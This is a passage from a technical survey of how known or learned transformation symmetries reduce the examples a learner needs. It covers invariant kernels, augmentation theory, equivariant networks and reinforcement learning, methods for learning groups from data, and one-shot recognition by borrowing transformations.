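where v is the error of the best possible estimate. With 31 examples and ten free weights this is 10v/20 = 0.5v. A learner that uses one common weight has a single input, the sum of the readings, and its excess error is v/29, or about 0.03v.

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, treat linear models in general. The reason that the benefit is strict, and not merely possible, takes a few lines. Let f be any fitted model and f̄ its average over the group, and write f = f̄ + r. The remainder r averages to zero over each orbit, while f̄ and the true invariant function t are constant there. If all poses are equally likely, the product of r and f̄ − t therefore averages to zero as well, and

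average of (f − t)² = average of (f̄ − t)² + average of r².

Averaging over the group removes the last term, so it improves every model that is not already invariant. Noise in the training data almost always makes an unconstrained model slightly non-invariant. This argument does not assume linearity, so it also applies to orbit averaging of a neural network under squared error.

A different calculation for linear learners uses the dimension of the space their inputs occupy. Anselmi, Rosasco and Poggio (2015), in *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning*, note that the number of examples a linear learner needs is proportional to this dimension. Suppose each picture is p × p pixels and shows an object of k × k pixels on a plain background. If the object can be anywhere, the dimension is p². If every object is first moved to the centre, the dimension is k², and the learner needs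 (p/k)² times fewer examples. For an object 10 pixels wide in a picture 100 pixels wide, that is a factor of 100.

The saving is less than a factor of 10,000, the number of positions in such a picture, because shifting the object by one pixel gives a picture that mostly overlaps the old one, and a linear learner already carries over some of what it has learned between overlapping pictures. Only about (p/k)² positions do not overlap one another. The gain also depends on centring the object, which is a form of canonicalisation. If the designer instead required the linear function itself to be invariant under shifts that wrap around the edges, the function would have to give every pixel the same weight, and could depend only on the total brightness.

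### Is augmentation the best use of a known symmetry?

Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, study yes-or-no classification with any class of candidate rules, such as those given by a kernel or a neural network. The size of a class is usually measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. The number of examples needed to reach an error ε is roughly the VC dimension divided by ε. Shao and colleagues define a smaller number, the VC dimension of orbits. This is the largest number of inputs, each from a different orbit, that can be labelled in every possible way by rules that are constant on those inputs' orbits. If a class can label k pictures in n orientations in every possible way, its VC dimension is nk and its VC dimension of orbits is k. For the class of all labellings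 of a circle under rotation, the VC dimension is infinite and the VC dimension of orbits is 1.

When some rule in the class is right on both the natural inputs and their transformed copies, the VC dimension of orbits determines how many examples the best learner needs, up to a logarithmic factor. Augmentation, which here means choosing any rule in the class that fits all the transformed copies of the training data, can need many more. It uses the symmetry of the training inputs but ignores that of the test inputs.

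Shao and colleagues construct a case where this matters. The inputs are the whole numbers from −100 to 100 without zero, and the symmetry changes the sign. Each rule in the class gives the label 1 to exactly 50 of the positive numbers and 0 to everything else. A rule that labels 7 as 1 must label −7 as 0, so it breaks the symmetry there. A learner that applies the symmetry to the test input can therefore answer 0 every time without seeing any examples. A learner that uses augmentation still has to pick a rule from the class. Suppose the data come only from the 50 positive numbers whose true label is 0, and the learner has seen 20 of them. Any rule that fits those 20 gives the label 1 to 50 of the 80 remaining positive numbers, so on average it is wrong on 37.5% of the data.

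This gap exists only when the class contains rules that are not invariant. If every rule is invariant, each one gives all inputs on an orbit the same label, so the VC dimension equals the VC dimension of orbits. Building the invariance into the architecture therefore avoids the gap, provided the architecture can still represent the right rule.

Augmentation can do harm even when the symmetry is correct. In another example from Shao and colleagues, the task is to distinguish land birds from water birds. The natural photographs always show the birds in front of a matching background, and the transformation swaps the backgrounds. This does not change the kind of bird, so the symmetry holds. Suppose the class contains only two rules, both based only on the background. One labelled photograph is enough to pick the right rule for natural pictures. After augmentation, every bird appears in front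 of both backgrounds with the same label, so neither rule fits, and the learner cannot distinguish the original photographs from the altered copies. It may then need a number of examples proportional to the number of different photographs. A learner that keeps the originals separate from the copies avoids this problem.

The learner must also know the group to benefit. For any class of rules, Shao and colleagues construct tasks with a symmetry that reduces the examples needed to a small number only if the learner has been told what the symmetry is. Otherwise, the learner still needs a number of examples proportional to the full VC dimension.

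### Neural networks

Very wide networks under certain kinds of training behave like kernel methods, so the kernel results carry over to them. Bounds for other equivariant networks are less exact. *A PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound for Equivariant Networks* (Behboodi et al., 2022) bounds the error on new data by the training error, counting narrowly correct answers as errors, plus a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows. This term depends on the sizes of the weights and on how each layer splits into blocks that the group transforms separately. Larger groups generally improve the bound, and the paper's experiments support this.

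They also review earlier bounds for invariant classifiers, in which the gap between training and test error shrinks as 1/√|G|. The gap usually shrinks as 1/√n for n examples, so this again amounts to multiplying the number of examples by |G|. But these are upper bounds on the error of an equivariant network, and cannot by themselves show that an ordinary network would need more data. Behboodi and Cesa also warn that if the network's size is fixed, a larger group forces more of the weights to be equal, which reduces the range of functions it can represent.

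### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, the learner chooses actions in a series of situations, called states, and receives rewards. Sample complexity here is the number of episodes in which the learner's behaviour falls short of the best possible by more than a set amount. A standard bound on this number is proportional to the number of state-action pairs. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this bound to the quotient of the problem, in which equivalent states count as one. On a ring of N positions where all rotations are symmetries, the quotient has N times fewer states, so the bound falls by a factor of N.

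Their general theorem multiplies separate savings for states, actions and possible next states. This overstates the total saving when one group moves states and actions together. For example, if quarter turns permute four states and four actions at the same time, the 16 state-action pairs fall into four orbits of four. Multiplying the two fourfold savings would give only one orbit. The result for the ring avoids this problem because its rotations leave the actions unchanged.

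For continuous states and actions, Mazouz and colleagues replace the number of states with a covering number, the smallest number of balls of a given radius needed to cover the quotient space. The radius shrinks as the required accuracy increases. If the balls are about a hundredth as wide as the space, removing one dimension divides the covering number by roughly 100. As in kernel regression, a continuous symmetry therefore saves more examples when the learner must be more accurate. The result assumes that the group acts freely and preserves distances, and that rewards and movements change smoothly. It also covers states and actions separately, so it can overcount in the same way.

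The measured savings on the ring did not closely match the factor N. With 30 positions, the ordinary learner needed about 3,016 steps and the equivariant one about 997, a factor of three. With 40 positions, they needed about 177,000 and 2,157, a factor of 82. The theory compares bounds, so the savings from an actual learning method can be larger or smaller than the ratio between them.

### Fewer examples do not always mean less computation

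Sample complexity doesn't measure computing time, and the methods that need the fewest examples can be very slow. The invariant kernel of Bietti and colleagues averages over every element of the group. For the group of all rearrangements of 24 entries, that means about 6 × 10²³ terms for each pair of inputs, unless someone finds a shortcut. The best learner of Shao and colleagues builds a new graph for every test input, with a node for each labelling of the inputs that the symmetry allows.

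Training a network by gradient descent faces a more basic obstacle. With the usual squared error, each training step depends on the labels only through correlations between the true function and other functions, and these correlations can be almost uninformative even when the symmetry is known. For example, suppose the inputs are lists of 50 entries, each 1 or −1. Each choice of places in the list defines a function that multiplies the entries there and adds up the products over all 50 cyclic shifts of the list, which makes it invariant under those shifts. Two such functions are uncorrelated unless their chosen places are shifts of each other, so there are more than 2⁵⁰/50, or about 22 trillion, mutually uncorrelated functions.

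If the true function is one of the candidates, about 4,000 random examples without noise are almost certain to rule out all the others, so the task needs little data. But the candidates are uncorrelated with each other, so the squares of any function's correlations with them add up to at most 1, and it can have a correlation above 0.01 with at most 10,000 of them. A learner that can detect only correlations above 0.01 can therefore check at most 10,000 candidates with each measurement, and would need about two billion measurements to check them all. The symmetry has reduced the number of candidates by a factor of about 50, but there are still far too many to check this way.

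*On the Hardness of Learning under Symmetries* (Kiani, Le, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) proves results of this kind for shallow convolutional networks, networks that process graphs, and networks made invariant by averaging. For methods that learn from correlations, including gradient descent, the computation needed to learn every function in these classes grows faster than any fixed power of the input size. These are worst-case results, so they do not rule out fast training on the functions that occur in practice.

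## How can a network learn a transformation group from data?

The savings in the last section depend on the learner knowing the group. When nobody can write the transformations down, a network has to infer them from data. Most methods learn an encoder, which turns each input into a list of numbers, and a matrix T(g) for each transformation g. Multiplying an input's list by T(g) should give the list for the input transformed by g. The matrices must compose as the transformations do, so T(g)T(h) = T(gh).

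The encoder is necessary because many transformations cannot be defined on pictures alone. If a mug's handle is out of view, a photograph does not determine how the mug will look after it turns. Cohen and Welling (2014), in *Transformation Properties of Learned Visual Representations*, therefore represented each object by one hidden list of numbers and each photograph of it by a rotation of that list. They trained a network to generate the photograph from the rotated list.

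Data can determine the matrices only up to a change of coordinates. If the matrices T(g) satisfy the composition rule, so do the matrices FT(g)F⁻¹ for any invertible F, and multiplying the encoder's output by F turns the first set into the second. This ambiguity does not affect composition. For example, if T represents a 30° turn and T¹² = I, the identity matrix, then (FTF⁻¹)¹² = FT¹²F⁻¹ = I.

### Learning a generator

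The transport operator method learns a matrix A, called the generator, and transforms a list x into exp(tA)x, where the number t sets the amount of transformation. Applying exp(tA) has the effect of many tiny steps, each of which adds a small multiple of Ax to x. The amounts of successive transformations add, so exp(sA)exp(tA) = exp((s + t)A), and exp(−tA) undoes exp(tA). The learned transformations therefore form a group for any A, and the data only determine which group. Culpepper and Olshausen applied the method to pictures in 2009.

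The training data are pairs of inputs that differ by a small transformation, such as successive frames of a video. For each pair (x₀, x₁), the method finds the t that brings exp(tA)x₀ closest to x₁, then adjusts A to reduce the remaining distances. The pairs don't need to be labelled with their t. The unit of t is arbitrary, because doubling A and halving every t leaves exp(tA) unchanged.

Data on small transformations may not determine the large ones. Suppose the point (1, 0) moves to about (0.98, 0.20) in the data. A rotation generator produces this at t = 0.2. A shear, which slides points upwards in proportion to their horizontal position, moves (1, 0) to (1, 0.20) at the same t, so slight noise can hide the difference. But at t = π/2 the rotation takes (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the shear takes it to (1, 1.57). Pairs that start from (0, 1) would distinguish the two generators, because only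 the rotation moves that point.

Some transformations have no generator. The determinant of exp(tA) is always positive, while a reflection of the plane has determinant −1, so no A can produce one. Independent transformations, such as horizontal and vertical shifts, each need their own generator. If the generators commute, exp(t₁A₁ + t₂A₂) is the same as applying one transformation after the other, in either order.

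### Transformations that preserve the data distribution

When pairs are not available, adversarial methods can use a collection of separate inputs and look for transformations that leave its distribution unchanged. In LieGAN, which Yang and colleagues published in 2023, one network learns generators and applies random amounts of them to the data, while a second network learns to distinguish the transformed inputs from the originals. Training adjusts the generators until the second network can't tell the two apart. LieGAN transforms the inputs directly, whereas its successor LaLiGAN encodes them first, so that a matrix acting on the encoded inputs can represent a complicated change in the originals.

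This approach requires the data distribution to be symmetric, not just the task. Rotating a photograph of a face doesn't change whose face it is, but most photographs show faces upright, so rotation changes the distribution of photographs. Because the identity transformation preserves every distribution, such methods also need an extra penalty to keep training from settling on it.

Small departures from exact symmetry can also mislead the search. *Blind Recovery of Latent Domains via Unsupervised Symmetry Discovery* (Efe and Ozakin, 2026) tested LieGAN on waveforms recorded at 15 points. When the shifts acted exactly on the 15 recorded values, LieGAN's generator had a similarity of 0.9999 to the true one (1 is a perfect match). When the underlying waveform shifted before it was recorded, the similarity fell to 0.45. The paper's own method, which also uses unpaired data, scored 0.995 and 0.986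 in the same two tests.

Preserving the distribution also doesn't guarantee that the transformations compose. *MIRROR* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies this for robots that see through a camera. The designer specifies the group, rotations in the plane of the table, and the method learns how each rotation changes the camera picture and the robot's command together. It encodes the picture, multiplies the code by a fixed rotation matrix, and decodes the result. The matrices compose exactly, but applying two transformations in turn requires decoding and re-encoding the picture in between, and any error in that step makes the result differ from applying the combined rotation once.

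Checking the identity and inverses is not enough to prevent this. Liu and colleagues give the example of the rule x → x + sin θ. A turn of 0° changes nothing, and a turn of −θ undoes a turn of θ, but two quarter turns add 2 to x while a half turn adds nothing. They therefore penalised composition errors as well as identity and inverse errors. This cut the average composition error on four simulated tasks to 0.72, from 1.84 for a version of LaLiGAN that penalised only identity errors.

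The errors affected the robot's success rate. The robot succeeded in 80.5% of attempts when it imitated the recorded commands without any symmetry. Orbit averaging over 16 of the learned rotations raised this to 85.1%, but the same averaging with the LaLiGAN transformations lowered it to 71.2%. Rotating the camera picture, with a matching rotation of the command, gave 79.3%. The camera viewed the table at an angle, so rotating the picture is not the same as rotating the scene.

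### Pairs that share an unknown transformation

Schmidt, Schneider and Bethge (2025), in *Equivariance by Contrast*, learn a group from sets of before-and-after pairs. The pairs in each set share one transformation, and the method needs no label for it. This is useful when many inputs undergo the same unknown change, such as when a laboratory applies one drug to many cells or a camera turns and moves everything in its view at once.

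The encoder turns both members of each pair into lists of d numbers. Least squares then finds the matrix R that best maps the "before" lists to the "after" lists. The method applies R to the encoding of another input from the same set and compares the result with the encodings of many candidates, one of which is the correct "after" input. Training adjusts the encoder so that the correct candidate is closer to the result than the wrong ones are, an approach called contrastive learning.

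In two dimensions, for example, two pairs can determine R. If R maps (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0), it is a quarter turn. But some matrix fits any two such pairs exactly, even if the encoder is bad, so testing the encoder requires a third pair. In d dimensions, the test requires d + 1 pairs for each transformation. Schmidt and colleagues found that about six to eight times as many worked well in practice.

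They also prove a theorem about what the method recovers. Suppose that each input comes from a hidden list of numbers x, that different lists give different inputs, and that each transformation g acts on x as a matrix R(g). If the data are varied enough and the trained model matches the true probabilities of the candidates exactly, the encoder outputs Lx for some invertible matrix L, and the learned matrices are LR(g)L⁻¹. No data can remove this change of coordinates, L. The theorem does not bound the error when data are limited or training is imperfect.

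In tests on synthetic data with up to a million pairs and three hidden dimensions, the learned encoding accounted for at least 99.7% of the variation in the hidden lists. This held for rotations, for rotations with reflections, and for invertible matrices in general.

On pictures, the method learned the transformations but lost some information about the objects. The pictures showed three shapes in six sizes, at 40 angles and 32 × 32 positions. After inferring a transformation from 84 pairs, the method ranked the correct picture among the top five of 20,000 candidates 99.9% of the time. But a simple classifier using the encoding identified the shape and size only 74% of the time, compared with almost 100% for a standard contrastive method that ignores the transformations. With more shapes and sizes, this accuracy fell to about 20%, while the ranking stayed nearly perfect. Learning the group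 well is therefore not enough for one labelled example to represent its whole orbit, because the encoding must also distinguish that orbit from others.

### Training an encoder with an operator

If the size of each transformation is known during training, a method can train the encoder and the latent operator together. *Learning Group Actions In Disentangled Latent Image Representations* (Swarnali, Zhang and Hossain, 2025) uses pairs of pictures labelled with the rotation between them. The network learns which entries of the encoding should rotate and which should stay fixed. When a cat turns beside a stationary ball, for instance, the entries for the ball should not change. A decoder then has to produce the rotated picture from the transformed encoding.

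In *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, Dinh and Deny (2026) use no decoder and test directly whether an operator learned from a few poses helps classify objects in other poses. They took handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset of 28 × 28 pixel images, coloured them blue, and placed them on random black-and-white checkerboards. They left out the 9s, which look like rotated 6s. In one experiment they rotated the digits in ten steps of 36° and trained on only the five angles from −72° to 72°. In two others they shifted the digits horizontally or vertically in steps of two pixels, with anything that left the image reappearing on the opposite side. This gives 14 positions along each axis, and they trained on the five from −4 to 4 pixels.

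The encoder is a single linear layer that turns each picture into 70 numbers. The operator φ is a 70 × 70 matrix that represents one step, so φᵏ represents k steps. In one version, φ is fixed. For rotations, it divides the 70 numbers into seven blocks of ten and moves every number to the next place in its block, so each block returns to its starting order after ten steps. In the other version, φ starts as a random matrix that preserves lengths, and training adjusts all its entries.

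Training repeats the following steps:

1. Transform a digit by k₁ steps and, separately, by k₂ steps, both within the training range.
2. Encode the two pictures and multiply the results by φ to the power −k₁ and −k₂. If φ imitates the transformation, both products describe the digit in its original pose.
3. Penalise the squared distance between the two products. This is the consistency loss.
4. Give the first product to a small classifier and penalise wrong labels.
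5. If φ is learned, also penalise ‖φᴺ − I‖, the amount by which N steps fail to return to the start.

Setting φ = I, the identity matrix, would satisfy the last penalty. But the consistency loss would then push a linear encoder to give the same output for all five poses, which would discard much of the information needed for classification.

Dinh and Deny set N to 70 and describe it as an upper bound that they did not have to tailor to the true number of steps. However, 70 is a multiple of both 10 and 14, so the correct operators satisfy the penalty exactly. N = 64 would have penalised the correct rotation, because 64 turns of 36° leave the digit 144° from its starting angle. The method therefore needs some knowledge of the group's size.

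To classify a new digit, the trained network first has to find its pose. Dinh and Deny encoded 2,000 other digits with known poses and moved the encodings back to the original pose to use as references. For each new digit, the method tries every possible number of steps back and keeps the one that brings the encoding closest to any of the references. The classifier then labels the resulting encoding. With ten rotations, this takes 20,000 comparisons per digit.

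The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy over the poses in each group for digits whose pose the method had to find. The network without an operator has the same encoder and classifier and was trained on the same range of poses.

| Transformation | Operator | Poses seen in training | Other poses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | None | 74.5–79.0% | 25.2–31.7% |
| Rotation | Fixed | 86.7–87.0% | 85.8–86.6% |
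| Rotation | Learned | 85.4–89.3% | 85.6–87.4% |
| Vertical shift | None | 78.5–83.3% | 13.6–51.1% |
| Vertical shift | Fixed | 93.9–94.2% | 93.6–93.9% |
| Vertical shift | Learned | 91.9–94.1% | 91.3–93.1% |
| Horizontal shift | None | 87.5–89.5% | 28.3–80.1% |
| Horizontal shift | Fixed | 94.1–94.5% | 89.6–94.3% |
| Horizontal shift | Learned | 92.2–94.2% | 71.7–93.0% |

For rotations and vertical shifts, the learned operator worked about as well outside the training range as inside it. For horizontal shifts, its accuracy fell steadily with distance, to 71.7% at 14 pixels, although Dinh and Deny write that operator models stay above 90% on shifts. Searching for the pose caused only part of this fall, since accuracy at 14 pixels was 83.7% even when the method was given the true shift. Horizontal shifts may be harder because handwritten digits are taller than they are wide. With training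 shifts of at most four pixels, few digits reach the left and right edges of the picture, so training hardly constrains the encoder there.

Finding the pose was the main source of error for rotations. Given the true angle, both operators reached 95–96% accuracy at every angle. With the fixed operator and 2,000 references, the search found the right angle only 71.5% of the time, though 87.0% of the digits were labelled correctly. With 100 references, these figures fell to 54.2% and 76.1%.

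Dinh and Deny also tested combinations of shifts. They trained on horizontal and vertical shifts separately, with one encoder and operator for each direction, and tested on digits that had moved in both directions. A group of 14 × 14 shifts has 196 combinations, of which at most 27 involve a single direction. In their accuracy maps, both the fixed and the learned operators kept high accuracy on most unseen combinations, and the learned one did slightly better in some corners. Without an operator, accuracy dropped quickly away from the training shifts. They gave the method the true shifts, so the test shows that the operators compose but not that a search could have found the right combination.

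The task is well suited to a linear encoder. Black and white pixels have equal red and blue values, so if the digits are pure blue, subtracting the red channel from the blue one removes the checkerboard exactly. This leaves a digit moving across a plain background, and a shift rearranges its pixels, which is a linear operation. If a linear encoder and φ agree on enough digits to span all possible pictures, they agree on every picture, and therefore for any number of steps. Rotating an object in depth is not linear in the pixels, and Dinh and Deny leave open how many layers an encoder would need for it. They also have no theoretical guarantee that a learned operator stays equivariant outside the training range.

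### What the data can settle

*Equivariance by Contrast* identifies a group from pairs. A learner can also use the task's own labels to find which transformations matter, if it has a known set of candidates to search. *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* (Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the true symmetries form an unknown subgroup H of a known finite group G, meaning a smaller group made of transformations in G.

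The algorithm draws transformations from G at random. For each one, it fits a function to the labelled data twice, once freely and once requiring that the transformation leave the function unchanged. It keeps the transformation if this requirement raises the error on held-out data by no more than a set threshold. Suppose G contains the twelve turns of the clock hand and the true function is invariant under quarter turns. Requiring invariance under a 90° turn removes unnecessary freedom and tends to lower the held-out error, whereas requiring it under a 30° turn forces the fitted function to make errors.

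The learner needs to keep at most log₂|H| transformations to generate H, because each new one that lies outside the group generated by the earlier ones at least doubles that group's size. The learner then has to impose invariance only for these generators, because invariance under all their compositions follows.

The algorithm is efficient only if H is a large part of G. If H makes up a share κ of G, a random draw from G lands in H with probability κ, and the algorithm needs roughly log|G|/κ draws. For the quarter turns, κ is 4/12. But if G contains all rearrangements of ten items and H only the ten cyclic shifts, κ is one in 362,880, and the algorithm needs millions of draws.

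H must also be identifiable from the true function. Soleymani and colleagues assume that this function is a random mixture, with no preferred direction, of all the H-invariant functions that the learner can represent. On a circle, the waves that are unchanged by quarter turns have frequencies 0, 4, 8, 12 and so on. A function that contained only frequency 12 would also be invariant under 30° turns, so no amount of data could show that H was the smaller group of quarter turns.

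Under these assumptions, a learner that combines a fixed, finite set of patterns needs at most a constant factor more examples when it does not know the group than when it does. This theorem is compatible with the result of Shao and colleagues that a learner who has not been told the symmetry may gain almost nothing from it, because they chose their tasks to be as hard as possible, while the theorem concerns typical functions and large subgroups. For general smooth functions, Soleymani and colleagues guarantee only the same error rate as a learner that uses no symmetry.

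Efe and Ozakin ask what can be recovered without labels or pairs. They suppose that each observation is a signal scrambled by an unknown linear map, such as a picture whose pixels are shuffled in the same way throughout the data set. A commutative group acts transitively and freely on the positions in the signal, so each position corresponds to one shift from a chosen origin. The method learns generators and a filter that together turn each observation back into a signal. It relies on the distribution of signals staying the same under shifts and on values at neighbouring positions being related.

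They show that the true shifts can be recovered, up to the choice of coordinates (such as the order and direction of the axes), if shifts are the only symmetries of the recovered signals' distribution. On shuffled MNIST pictures of 15 × 15 pixels, the recovered pictures had a correlation of 0.995 with the originals, compared with 0.790 for the best alternative. At 27 × 27 pixels, the figures were 0.947 and 0.702.

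Because this action is transitive only on positions, one labelled digit does not determine the labels of most other digits. In one of their experiments, however, the inputs lie close to a single orbit. The data were about 1,100 recordings from 110 neurons in the visual cortex of a mouse that was watching striped patterns at six orientations. Without any labels, the method arranged the recordings around a circle, and their positions had a correlation of 0.85 with the true orientations. The correlation is below 1 because the neurons also respond to other things, such as the mouse's movement. The method could not recover the circle's starting point. One recording with a known orientation would supply it, consistent with the single-example theorem, and a second would generally show in which direction the angles increase.

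### The cost in examples

A network must use data to learn a group before the group can reduce the number of labels it needs. With ten shapes in 36 poses, an ordinary learner needed about 758 labelled examples to reach the same error that a learner with known rotations reached after 20. If learning the rotations takes 2,000 pictures with known poses, and each counts as one labelled example, one such task takes 2,020 examples in total instead of 758. In general, suppose learning the group takes m examples and then reduces the number needed per task from n₀ to n₁. Learning the group then uses fewer examples overall once there are more than m/(n₀ − n₁) tasks, which here means from the third task onward.

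The data for learning the group may be easier to get than class labels. Schmidt and colleagues only need to know that a set of pairs shares a transformation. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the robot learned its behaviour and the transformations from the same recordings, 100,000 steps for each task, so learning the symmetry took extra computing time but no extra recordings. But the recordings have to contain the symmetry. If the drawer faces the same way in all of them, the learned transformations may collapse to the identity.

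Dinh and Deny trained on roughly 43,000 digits with class labels and known poses, and the search used 2,000 more digits with known poses. A computer generated all the transformed pictures, so nobody had to label the poses by hand. But anyone who can program the transformation can also use it to augment the training data at all ten angles, and their experiments do not include a network trained that way. The method is more clearly useful when the transformation comes from the world and the data cover only part of its range. The amount of data collection it requires then depends on how many objects someone must observe in several known poses, and on whether the operator also works for objects outside that set.

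## Can a transformation learned on some objects be applied to an object seen once?

Suppose a network has learned from pictures of many objects how rotation changes an image, and then receives one labelled picture of a new object. If the learned rotation also applies to the new object, the network can rotate any later view back and compare it with that picture. Researchers have been trying to make this work since at least 2000, at first with handwriting.

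### Transformations borrowed from the letter A

Miller, Matsakis and Viola (2000), in *Learning from One Example Through Shared Densities on Transforms*, built a digit classifier from one example of each digit. They assumed that handwriting varies in position, size, angle and slant in much the same way whatever the character. Their model treats each written character as a standard character changed by an affine transformation (any combination of shifting, rotating, stretching and shearing). They specified the affine transformations in advance and learned from data how probable each one is.

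The data were 100 images of the letter A. To find out how they differed, Miller and colleagues aligned them by a procedure they call congealing:

1. Measure how much the images disagree at each pixel. The measure is entropy, which is 0 if the pixel has the same colour in every image and 1 bit if it is black in half of them and white in the other half.
2. For each image in turn, try a small shift, rotation, shear or change of scale, and then its inverse. Keep whichever one lowers the total entropy over all pixels.
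3. Rescale all the images together to keep their average size the same. Otherwise the procedure could lower the entropy by shrinking every letter to nothing.
4. Repeat until no change helps.

This gives each A a transformation that aligns it with the others. The inverse turns the aligned letter back into the handwritten one, so the 100 inverses are a sample of how handwriting varies.

Miller and colleagues turned this sample into a probability density that is high near the sampled transformations. They measured the distance between two transformations T and U by how far T⁻¹U is from the identity, which uses the group structure. Subtracting one matrix from the other would give inconsistent distances. For example, if T and U both double the size of a picture and their angles differ by 1°, their matrices differ by four times as much as if both halved it. T⁻¹U is a rotation by 1° in both cases.

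They then applied the 100 transformations to the single example of each digit and congealed the 100 resulting copies. To classify a new character, they aligned it with each of the ten digits. The score for a digit combined how well the aligned character matched it with how probable the aligning transformation was.

Matching new characters directly with the ten examples was 29.7% accurate. Aligning them first raised accuracy to 60.0%, and including the probabilities of the transformations raised it to 89.3%. The probabilities matter because an affine transformation can make the wrong digit fit. For example, an 8 squeezed to a tenth of its width is a good match for a 1. Even with 1,000 examples of each digit, alignment alone reduced accuracy from 92.5% to 87.3%, and adding probabilities learned from the digits raised it to 96.4%. Treating every affine transformation as equally likely is a mistake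 in this task because it brings the orbits of different digits too close together.

Miller and colleagues picked a clear specimen of each digit by hand, so the ten examples were not typical of what a learner would meet by chance. *Data Driven Image Models through Continuous Joint Alignment* (Learned-Miller, 2006), a follow-up by the same first author, gives an average accuracy of 74.7% for randomly chosen examples. Nearest-neighbour matching without the borrowed transformations reached 32.6%. Borrowing transformations from other characters therefore still improves accuracy greatly, but accuracy also depends heavily on which example the learner sees.

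Learned-Miller also checked whether different characters vary in similar ways. He congealed 100 images of each of ten letters and compared the ten resulting distributions of transformations. Each distribution was closer to those of the other letters than to a bell-shaped distribution centred on the identity. This supports sharing the distribution across characters, but the bell-shaped distribution is a weak baseline, and Learned-Miller does not regard the comparison as proof.

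One distribution cannot suit every character if the range of angles is large. A 0 is still a 0 when it is upside down, but a 6 becomes a 9. *Learning to Transform for Generalizable Instance-wise Invariance* (Singhal, Esteves and colleagues, 2023) therefore trains a network to predict a separate distribution of transformations for each image. A classifier then averages its predictions over transformations drawn from that distribution. The network is trained to make the distributions as wide as possible without causing wrong predictions. On the digits 0, 1, 5, 6 and 9, it learned to rotate the 0s, 1s and 5s through nearly the full circle, but the 6s and 9s by only about 90° either way.

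The prediction depends on the image and not on its class, so it can be applied to classes absent from training. Singhal and colleagues trained a network on rotated copies of two pictures of video-game characters, then used it to align MNIST digits that they had rotated by up to 45° in either direction. It aligned the 0s, 1s, 3s, 8s and 9s but failed on others, including the 4s and 6s, which have more than one plausible alignment. Miller and colleagues had earlier found the same problem with the digit 4. When they spread copies of a single 4 over more than 68°, congealing produced two groups, with the horizontal strokes of one overlapping the vertical strokes of the other.

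### Stored views of other objects

*Unsupervised learning of invariant representations with low sample complexity* (Anselmi, Leibo and colleagues, 2014) proposes a method that does not need a formula for the transformation. The method stores many views of some familiar objects, called templates, and describes a new object by comparing its one available view with every stored view.

The comparison is a dot product, written ⟨I, t⟩, which multiplies each pixel of the image I by the matching pixel of the template t and adds up the results. Suppose that each transformation g is linear and preserves the norm, or length, of an image, as any rearrangement of its pixels does. Then g also preserves dot products, because these depend only on norms:

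⟨a, b⟩ = (‖a + b‖² − ‖a − b‖²)/4.

So ⟨gI, gs⟩ = ⟨I, s⟩ for any image s. Choosing s = g⁻¹t gives

⟨gI, t⟩ = ⟨gI, g(g⁻¹t)⟩ = ⟨I, g⁻¹t⟩.

The left-hand side requires a transformed view of the new object, which nobody has seen, but we can compute the right-hand side using only the original view and a transformed view of the template that is already in memory.

The signature of I is the collection of values ⟨I, gt⟩ for every g in the group, in any order. Another view of the same object, hI, has the values ⟨hI, gt⟩ = ⟨I, h⁻¹gt⟩. As g runs through the whole group, so does h⁻¹g, so the two views have the same values in a different order.

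For example, let the group be the cyclic shifts of four pixels, and let I = (3, 1, 0, 0) and t = (1, 2, 0, 0). The table compares the four stored views of t with I and with a shifted copy of I.

| Stored view of t | Dot product with (3, 1, 0, 0) | Dot product with (0, 3, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0, 0) | 5 | 6 |
| (0, 1, 2, 0) | 1 | 5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 0, 0, 1) | 6 | 0 |

Both columns contain the values {5, 1, 0, 6}. The system obtains a description of the new object that stays the same when the object moves, without needing to see it move.

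The memory must cover enough of the group. Without the last view of t, the two columns would be {5, 1, 0} and {6, 5, 1}, which differ. Anselmi and colleagues prove that a partial set of views is enough if the object's dot products with the missing views are zero, both before and after it moves. This condition favours small templates when the transformations are shifts, because a small template overlaps the object in few positions.

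Scaling an image changes its norm. Doubling the width and height of two images multiplies their dot product by four and each norm by two. Anselmi and colleagues therefore divide each dot product by the product of the two images' norms, which cancels the change.

An invariant signature is useful only if it differs between objects, which depends on how the system summarises the values. With the same template, the image (2, 2, 0, 0) gives {6, 2, 0, 4}. These values have the same maximum (6) and average (3) as those for I, but their sum of squares is 56 instead of 62. The template matters too. With t = (1, 0, 0, 0), the image (3, 1, 0, 0) and its mirror image (1, 3, 0, 0) have the same four values, although no shift turns one into the other. A system therefore needs several templates. Anselmi and colleagues show that the number of randomly chosen templates needed to compare n images to a given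 precision grows only with the logarithm of n.

The views can come from ordinary video, because successive frames usually show the same object. The system only has to keep each template's views together, and it doesn't need labels for the objects or for how much they moved. In this theory, the designer specifies the dot product and the rule for summarising the values, but not the individual transformations, which are captured in the stored views.

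One labelled view of a car therefore gives the right signature for every other view of that car. A different car lies on a different orbit, so whether the label helps with that car depends on how similar the two cars are in the same pose. Anselmi and colleagues tested this by classifying computer-generated pictures of cars and airplanes. A simple classifier gave each test picture the label of the training picture whose pixels correlated best with it. The objects varied in position, size, lighting and viewpoint in one version of the task, and were all in a standard pose under standard lighting in the other. One training image per class was enough for good performance with the standardised pictures.

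The pictures in this test came from three-dimensional models, so the experimenters could standardise them by rendering every object in the same pose. The result supports the claim that this task needs many examples because pose and lighting change, but it does not test whether stored templates can remove those changes.

In *The Invariance Hypothesis Implies Domain-Specific Regions in Visual Cortex*, Leibo, Liao and colleagues (2015) tested the templates directly, using shifts. They stored shifted views of 30 objects, either faces or patterns of random noise. The system then received one centred picture of a new object and had to distinguish further pictures of it from pictures of other objects, shown up to 40 pixels off centre. For each template, the signature kept only the highest dot product.

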